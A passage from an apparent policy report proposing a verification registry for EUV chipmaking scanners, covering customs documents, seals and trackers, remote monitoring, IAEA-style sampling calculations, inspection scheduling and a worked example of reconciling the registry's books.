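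A week is a reasonable time to search for one missing module, because nobody can build a scanner from a single wafer stage. If all 40 crates failed to arrive, or if the missing crate held the optics, the registry should start its inquiry the same day.

### What customs papers already provide

Whenever a shipment crosses a customs border, the exporter declares the goods with their value and weight, the carrier issues a waybill, and the importer files a declaration. These existing records come from different parties, so they are a useful check on the vendor's entries.

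Customs records are less useful for identifying a scanner, because the international tariff code for chipmaking machines, 8486.20, also covers etching and deposition tools. The classification rules treat a machine that arrives in pieces as a complete machine, but this works best when all the pieces arrive together. If they come on several aircraft, customs may have a separate declaration for each load. ASML has agreed rulings on classification and valuation with several customs authorities. It holds licenses that simplify procedures, and some authorities certify it as a trusted trader. These arrangements speed up deliveries, but they may mean that officers examine fewer of its crates.

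Demonstration goods can travel under an ATA carnet, a customs document for temporary admission that a chamber of commerce issues for up to a year. It lets the holder bring in samples, professional equipment or exhibition goods without paying import duty and tax. The carnet lists the goods, often with serial numbers, and customs officers stamp a page each time the goods enter or leave a country. If the goods do not leave on time, the holder or the chamber that guaranteed the carnet must pay the duty and tax.

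An ATA carnet is close to what a registry needs, since it identifies an item, names a responsible party and sets a return date. But the main penalty for failing to return the item is financial, and because many countries charge no duty on chipmaking equipment, it may amount to little more than sales tax. That would not deter anyone who wanted a scanner for a secret fab. A carnet also does not record what happens between border crossings, so if engineers replaced the optics during a demonstration, the same frame could go home with different ones. Taiwan, ASML's second-largest market in 2025, is outside the ATA system and uses similar documents under separate agreements.

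A carnet does not replace an export license, but some temporary exports do not need an individual license. The TMP license exception in the American export regulations covers equipment for exhibition and demonstration, among other things. The exporter must keep ownership and effective control of the item, use it no more than the demonstration requires and bring it back within a year. The exporter may normally show it at one site for no more than 120 days after installation and debugging. The European Union's general authorization for trade fairs requires the goods to return within 120 days.

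These time limits would hardly work for a whole High-NA scanner, though they fit single modules and small tools much better. If installation took six months, the European limit would expire before anyone had seen the machine run, and a full 120-day demonstration under the American exception would leave at most two months to take the machine apart and ship it both ways.

The exception also leaves little record, because the exporter decides for itself whether it meets the conditions and does not apply for a license. Officials may know about the export only from the customs declaration. A scanner registry should require an ordinary transit entry for every temporary export, recording the carnet or license exception used. The machine would still count toward the vendor's ceiling for demonstration systems while it was abroad. If the customer decided to keep it, the vendor would have to file the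 sale before the papers expired.

### Seals, trackers and shock sensors

Between two receipts, the registry has to rely on devices attached to the crates. The common types answer different questions.

| Device | What it proves | How it fails in transit |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered seal | Nobody has opened that closure since the vendor sealed it | A thief removes another panel or fits a copy of the seal; customs officers cut it; rough handling breaks it |
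| Location tracker | Where the tracker has been | Someone takes it off and sends it along the planned route; a steel container blocks the signal; the battery runs out at sea |
| Shock, tilt or temperature sensor | Whether someone dropped, tipped or overheated the crate | A careful thief does not set it off; ordinary bumps do |

A seal is the best evidence that a crate's contents have not changed. Someone could replace a set of optics with scrap metal of the same weight, and neither a scale nor a tracker would detect the swap. But if the whole crate disappears, the seal disappears with it, and the registry would learn of the loss only when the crate failed to arrive.

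A tracker would raise the alarm sooner, but only if it stayed in the crate, so it should go inside, under the seal. Gaps in its signal are normal, because trackers often have to stop transmitting during flights, and a container deep in a stack at sea may be out of contact for weeks. The registry could ask for the full recorded route when the crate arrives and compare it with the carriers' receipts.

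ASML has its own reasons to monitor shocks and heat, so shock and temperature sensors would be the easiest to introduce. Simple shock sensors change color after a hard knock but do not record when it happened. Electronic recorders keep a history, which can help expose a false route. For example, the recorder in a crate that was supposedly on a truck for six hours should show six hours of vibration. A recorder that also measures light can reveal that someone opened the crate in a lit room, even if they left the seal untouched.

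With so many crates, some seals will break by accident. Suppose each has a 1% chance of breaking on a journey. For a machine in 250 crates, the probability that at least one breaks is:

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If all 250 crates were sealed, almost every delivery would have at least one broken seal, and inspectors would soon stop taking broken seals seriously. If the frame and tracked modules fill ten of the crates, the probability of a broken seal among those ten is only about 10%. The vendor could seal all 250 crates but put trackers and recorders in just the ten. The buyer would have to write a note about a broken seal on a crate of hoses, while an inspector would attend the unpacking if the broken seal were on the optics.

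## Checking the records against the machines

Receipts and seals let a registry track a machine's movements, but someone still has to confirm that every machine in the accounts exists and is where its custodian reported it. Installed scanners already send the vendor some evidence of this every day over a network.

### What a remote connection can confirm

Since 2005 ASML has connected to machines in customers' fabs through a secure network product called secureWISE. Gerhardt's *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (2025), a set of slides by an ASML engineer, describes how the company uses it. The link supports all of ASML's equipment, and the company monitors its scanners' performance around the clock. Its engineers can download data and view a machine's screen remotely, but they can take control only if the operator approves. An EUV machine has about 1,500 sensors and generates about 4.5 terabytes of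 data a day, according to ASML (2023).

ASML relied on this link in the 2026 dispute over an EUV machine allegedly in China. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* describes an internal presentation, according to which the company can detect an interruption or abnormal activity, and customers need its direct help to dismantle, move and reinstall a scanner.

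A live connection is good evidence that a scanner is assembled and switched on. It is weaker evidence of the scanner's location, because a customer could relay the data through another site. A lost connection is ambiguous, because the customer may be repairing its network or the fault may be at ASML. TweakTown's *EUV lithography machine leader ASML struck by IT outage* reports that a global IT outage once disrupted ASML's facilities. A similar failure could make hundreds of scanners appear to go offline at once.

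If each of the 314 EUV machines that ASML listed as operating lost its connection unexpectedly once a year, the registry would have about six cases a week. It could ignore the short ones, since nobody can dismantle and remove a scanner in a few hours. If a machine stayed offline for three days without a maintenance notice, the registry could ask the operator to explain and send an inspector if the answer was unconvincing.

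A government might also cut the link on purpose. NL Times (2024) carried a report that ASML could disable machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, so anyone planning to seize scanners, or to leave the treaty and keep using them, would have a reason to disconnect them first.

ASML's claim about moving machines is fairly convincing when someone wants to run the scanner again, but much less so when they want to take it apart, because a thief who needs only the optics doesn't have to reinstall the machine.

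The remote link covers the groups outside the production fleet very unevenly:

| Group | What the link can confirm | What inspectors still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Research scanners | That a connected machine is running | Its location, and what it is printing |
| Demonstration systems | The same, but the vendor is both the user and the source of the data | Almost everything |
| Machines in assembly | Nothing until engineers switch the machine on | Frames and installed modules |
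| Machines in crates or storage | Nothing | Seals, and the contents if a seal is broken |
| Spare modules and dismantled machines | Nothing | Serial numbers |

SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, has bought a single EUV scanner, and Tom's Hardware reports that it is still in the Netherlands. If that machine is in storage, an inspector would have to check it in person, because a disconnected scanner sends no data.

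Even for connected machines, the registry would have to trust the vendor's reports. ASML has a strong interest in reporting that no scanner is missing, and the companies it would have to report are its customers. The problem is worse with a state-owned vendor such as Aishengna, because its data would come from the government the registry was checking.

The registry could reduce this dependence by having each scanner send it a short message directly, with the serial number, the time and the pulse count. A message this short would reveal little about the customer's process. A cryptographic signature would show which machine had sent the message and that nobody had altered it. According to its glossary of nuclear safeguards, the IAEA (2022) requires similar authentication for its own instruments and has procedures for sharing equipment with a facility's operator without losing its independence.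 To prevent someone from replaying old messages, the registry could send a random number for the scanner to include in its next reply.

PDF Solutions, the American company that owns secureWISE, might keep its own connection records. If so, the registry could compare them with ASML's. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes much of the IAEA's effectiveness to this kind of cross-checking. The agency compares what a country declares with what inspectors find and with outside information such as news reports and trade data.

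### How many items inspectors have to check

Inspectors can save time by checking a random sample, but how much they save depends on how many missing items they need to be able to detect.

Suppose a country has 60 scanners and one is missing. If inspectors choose n of them at random, the chance that the missing one is in their sample is n/60. For 95% confidence they need:

n/60 ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ 57

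Inspectors would still have to check 57 of the 60 machines if they sampled, so they might as well check them all. A registry in which a single scanner matters should always require a full count.

Modules are different if only a larger loss would matter. Suppose warehouses hold 2,000 spare modules and 20 are missing. The first module that inspectors look for is present with probability 1,980/2,000. If it is there, 1,979 of the remaining 1,999 are also present, and so on. The probability that n checks find nothing wrong is therefore:

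P(miss) = (1,980/2,000) × (1,979/1,999) × … × ((1,981 − n)/(2,001 − n))

The chance of missing all 20 is 5.05% with 276 checks and 4.99% with 277, so 277 checks are enough to find at least one with 95% confidence.

The IAEA uses a simpler formula that gives almost the same answer. Each missing item has a chance of n/N of being in a sample of n from a total of N, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. If D items are missing, the chance that all of them escape is roughly (1 − n/N)ᴰ. Setting this equal to β, the risk of failure that the inspectors will accept, gives:

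n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The formula gives exactly 57 for one missing scanner among 60, and 279 for 20 missing modules among 2,000. The table shows how quickly the work grows as the number of missing modules falls.

| Missing modules among 2,000 | Checks needed for 95% confidence, by the IAEA formula |
|---|---|
| 50 | 117 |
| 20 | 279 |
| 5 | 902 |
| 1 | 1,900 |

A sample of 277 has only a 14% chance of including any particular module, so inspectors should check every spare set of optics. They can sample the rest, because a few light sources or wafer stages are of little use without optics.

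The 95% standard is also stricter than some that nuclear inspectors use. The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how much assurance it needs. At 90%, the module inspection would take 218 checks.

These calculations assume that the owner cannot predict the sample. If inspectors always checked every seventh shelf, an owner could keep the genuine modules on those shelves. After arriving, inspectors should draw the serial numbers at random from a list the owner has already submitted.

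The calculations also assume that inspectors recognize a fake when they see one. Nuclear inspectors have to consider dummy fuel assemblies, and a warehouse operator could similarly put a number plate on an empty housing. If inspectors recognized a fake only 80% of the time, the 277 checks would have about a 90% chance of exposing at least one of 20 fakes. A set of optics with one mirror missing would be even harder to recognize. Inspectors might therefore ask the vendor's engineers to open a small share of the sampled modules in a clean room while the inspectors watch.

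### Counting several sites at once

A full count can still be wrong if the owner moves items during it. Suppose two warehouses should each hold six sets of optics, but the second has only five. Inspectors visit the first warehouse on Monday and find six. That night the owner sends one set to the second warehouse, where inspectors find six on Thursday. The IAEA calls this "borrowing". To prevent it, the agency sometimes inspects two or more facilities in a country at the same time or within a short period.

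Simultaneous counts work even if the owner has copied the number plate, because the owner would still need two sets of optics on the same day.

The counts can happen at different times, as long as the gap between them is shorter than the fastest possible trip between the sites. An installed scanner takes weeks to dismantle and move, so inspectors could spread visits to fabs over several days. They would have to count spare modules at all the sites within a few hours, though, because a crated module can cross a continent overnight.

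ASML alone keeps parts in more than 50 warehouses, and sending a team to each of them on the same day would be expensive. Inspectors could get the same result more cheaply by counting the optics at one warehouse and sealing them in place until their colleagues had finished at the others. A fab that urgently needed a sealed spare could still have it, but would have to notify the registry before breaking the seal.

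Surprise visits are another option. At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA may replace simultaneous inspections with random ones at short notice. The operator sends details of its stock and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often every day. When inspectors arrive, they compare what they see with a declaration the operator made before it knew they were coming. Warehouses could likewise send a daily list of tracked modules, which their stock systems could produce automatically.

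The rule on simultaneous counts should extend across borders, since a company with warehouses in two countries could borrow machines from one to satisfy inspectors in the other. Two governments could also cooperate to hide a shortage. The registry itself should choose the sites for each count and vary which ones it pairs.

### Seals and cameras at storage sites

If inspectors have checked a crated scanner and sealed the crates, and the seals are intact at the next visit, they can accept the earlier result instead of repeating the check. This is called continuity of knowledge, and it is especially valuable for optics, which inspectors cannot unpack in an ordinary warehouse.

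According to the IAEA, inspectors must check not only the seal but also the wire or cable that attaches it and the container. The agency uses single-use seals with a unique number and markings, and reusable electronic seals that continuously monitor a loop, such as a fiber-optic cable, and record every opening and closing. Single-use seals would suit crates that stay in storage for a few weeks. An electronic seal would be better for a scanner that might stay for a year, because it records when someone opened it.

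Cameras record tampering that seals miss, such as someone cutting through the side of a crate. The IAEA normally applies two measures when nuclear material is difficult to check again, so that inspectors don't have to start over if one fails. Crated optics are also difficult to check again, so a storage site that holds them should have both seals and cameras.

A scanner's main frame can leave a building only through a large door. If inspectors have confirmed the floor plan, a few cameras aimed at the large doors could cover every exit a whole machine could use. The registry could do this even at a sensitive site, since the cameras would not need to film the work inside. Modules are smaller, so their storage rooms would need their own cameras.

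Each camera should regularly send the registry a signal that it is working. Otherwise, inspectors might arrive after three months and discover that a camera failed on the second day. If a seal breaks or a camera loses power, the custodian should report it immediately, as nuclear operators normally must. Inspectors would then check the modules directly.

The IAEA shows that this can work on a large scale. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

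Inspectors who lose access can also lose track of the material they monitor, as the IAEA's recent experience in Iran shows. The agency stopped its verification work there when Israel's attacks on nuclear sites began in June 2025, according to IAEA (2025). A year later its inspectors still could not visit the affected facilities, as ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported. Iran had not told them how much of its enriched uranium had survived or where it was.

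After the United States and Iran reached an interim accord in June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspectors' first goal on any return visit would be to check whether the seals on material they had already examined were intact and whether anything was missing (Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)).

Seals could help a scanner registry recover from a similar break in inspections, because inspectors could accept whatever was still sealed and concentrate on the rest. Seals would not help while inspectors were shut out. After a long interruption, the registry should mark the affected accounts as unverified rather than carry the old balance forward.

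### How often to inspect, and what it would cost

The IAEA bases the frequency of its inspections partly on "conversion time", the time a country would need to turn diverted material into parts for a bomb. It puts this at 7–10 days for plutonium metal and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors have to check plutonium more often to discover a diversion in time.

A registry could base its inspection schedule on how soon a diverted scanner could start printing. Intel's first High-NA machine took about four months to ship and assemble, and engineers then had to calibrate it. A thief without the vendor's help would probably need longer. Inspectors who checked stored machines every three months would probably discover a theft before the scanner had printed anything.

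| Items | Time before they could print for a secret project | Suggested checks |
|---|---|---|
| Crated machines and spare optics | At least four months | Every three months |
| Machines at the vendor's factory | None for a finished machine, months for one in early assembly | Every three months, with dates from the assembly records |
| Demonstration and research scanners | None, because they already work | Monthly usage data and at least two visits a year |
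| Other spare modules | Longer than for a crated machine | A random sample once a year |
| Production scanners | Months, if someone moves them | A full count once a year, and the remote link |

Some inspections should be random. If all the dates were fixed, an owner could remove a machine the day after an inspection and have three months to hide the loss. But if visits were entirely random and averaged four a year, there would be about a 37% chance of none in a given three-month period. A fixed quarterly check with a few surprise visits in between would avoid both problems.

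For routine nuclear inspections, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may also make some visits without notice. A week's notice is harmless for an installed scanner, but at a warehouse it would give the owner enough time to borrow a module from another country.

The work these checks would take is hard to estimate because the registry does not exist, but nuclear inspections give a rough scale. Aparo's *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* reports that in 2018 the IAEA spent nearly 14,000 days in the field on more than 3,000 inspections and other checks, a little under five days each. More than 900 people did the work, including technical staff.

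An EUV registry that visited 60 sites with scanners twice a year on average, and 50 warehouses four times, would make 320 visits a year. At the IAEA's average number of days per visit, these would take about 1,500 days, or roughly a tenth of the agency's field effort in 2018. Reading serial numbers is simpler than measuring plutonium, so the visits might be shorter. The total would be considerably higher if the registry also covered DUV machines, because there are thousands of them.

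Inspections that interrupted production would be expensive for fabs. According to ASML, a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. Even at €2,000 a minute, a one-hour stop would cost €120,000. Owners should therefore mount number plates where inspectors can read them while the machine runs. Inspectors could wait for scheduled maintenance to check modules deep inside a scanner.

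Access to the machines would probably cause more disputes than cost would. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that proves a country's compliance may also make that country feel less secure. For example, even a glance at an unreleased machine in an assembly hall could help a competitor.

Uranium enrichment plants had a similar problem, because the arrangement of their centrifuges is secret. Under a system called limited frequency unannounced access, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, take measurements and samples, and apply seals. The number of visits depends on the plant's design and operation. The procedures protect technical details of the enrichment process.

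At ASML, inspectors could follow an agreed route through the assembly hall, with new components covered. They would count frames and read serial numbers but take no photographs. If a cover hid a serial number plate, ASML would have to show them the plate another way.

The inspectors' nationality would matter too. A country can refuse a particular IAEA inspector, and Taiwan or the Netherlands might well refuse Chinese inspectors at their most advanced sites. China could refuse American ones. A registry could allow some refusals but require each country to accept enough inspectors to keep inspections on schedule. It should also keep detailed inventories confidential. Krawec recommends confidentiality for lists of data-center hardware, but rates the feasibility of such lists as low for now because no central body has the power to demand them.

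### Closing the books for one year

An invented registry can show how the records and the inspections fit together. On January 1 it has 30 scanners at the factory, 6 demonstration systems, 5 research scanners, 4 machines in transit and 300 in production, a total of 345. During the year it records these events:

- The vendor builds 50 machines. It ships 48 machines from the factory and keeps two as demonstration systems.
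- The vendor sells one older demonstration system, which goes into transit.
- Of the machines in transit, 46 reach production fabs and one reaches a research center.
- Owners dismantle three production machines.

The registry calculates each book balance on December 31, and inspectors compare it with a physical inventory. If a machine is at sea that day, they check it when the ship reaches port.

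| Account | Opening | In | Out | Book balance | Count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 30 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Demonstration | 6 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Research | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| In transit | 4 | 49 | 47 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Production | 300 | 46 | 3 | 343 | 343 | 0 |
| Total | 345 | 148 | 101 | 392 | 391 | 1 |

The table leaves out the three dismantled machines, which are now in the account for retired machines. The 392 machines in the books are the original 345, plus 50 new ones, minus those three. The books balance, but one scanner is missing from the transit account.

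Inspectors have found five of the six machines on the list, and the serial numbers show that the missing one is scanner 371. It left the factory on December 8 and was due to arrive by sea at a production fab on January 25. The last receipt came from a warehouse at the port, but inspectors found an empty space there.

No deadline had passed, so the registry had no earlier reason to ask about scanner 371. The IAEA sends countries regular lists of shipments that it cannot match with a receipt, but a similar list would not have helped here, because every machine in transit is unmatched until it arrives.

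The registry now has to work out which record is wrong. Each possible explanation would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What the count would show elsewhere | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner never left the factory | 31 machines at the factory | No carrier's receipt for the crates |
| It reached the fab early, and nobody reported it | 344 machines in production | The fab's delivery log |
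| It went to a research center by mistake | 7 research scanners | The carrier's waybill |
| The vendor registered one machine twice | No surplus | Optics deliveries and factory test reports |
| The crates are at an unlisted warehouse | No surplus | Receipts, and the trackers' routes |
| Someone has stolen it | No surplus | A break in the chain of receipts |

The count makes the first three explanations unlikely if inspectors also looked for machines that were not on their lists. Inspectors who only checked off the 343 expected production scanners could have missed an unlisted one.

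The registry then checks whether scanner 371 ever existed. The optics supplier's records include a set of optics with the serial number listed for it, and the customer signed the scanner's factory test in November. The vendor therefore did not register the same machine twice.

According to the delivery records, a carrier signed for every crate at the factory on December 8, and the port warehouse signed for them the next day, with all the seals intact. According to the warehouse's log, a trucking company collected them on December 18. But the trucking company has no record of the job, the shipping line never received the crates, and customs has no export declaration. The trackers sent their last signals from the warehouse on December 18.

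The crates therefore went missing between the warehouse's loading dock and the next signature. The vendor is still the custodian, and the warehouse is the last company known to have held them. A paperwork mistake could have sent them to the wrong depot, or someone could have stolen them with a false collection order. The records fit both explanations, so the registry opens an investigation the same day, starting with the collection order, the warehouse's camera footage and the people who were working at the dock.
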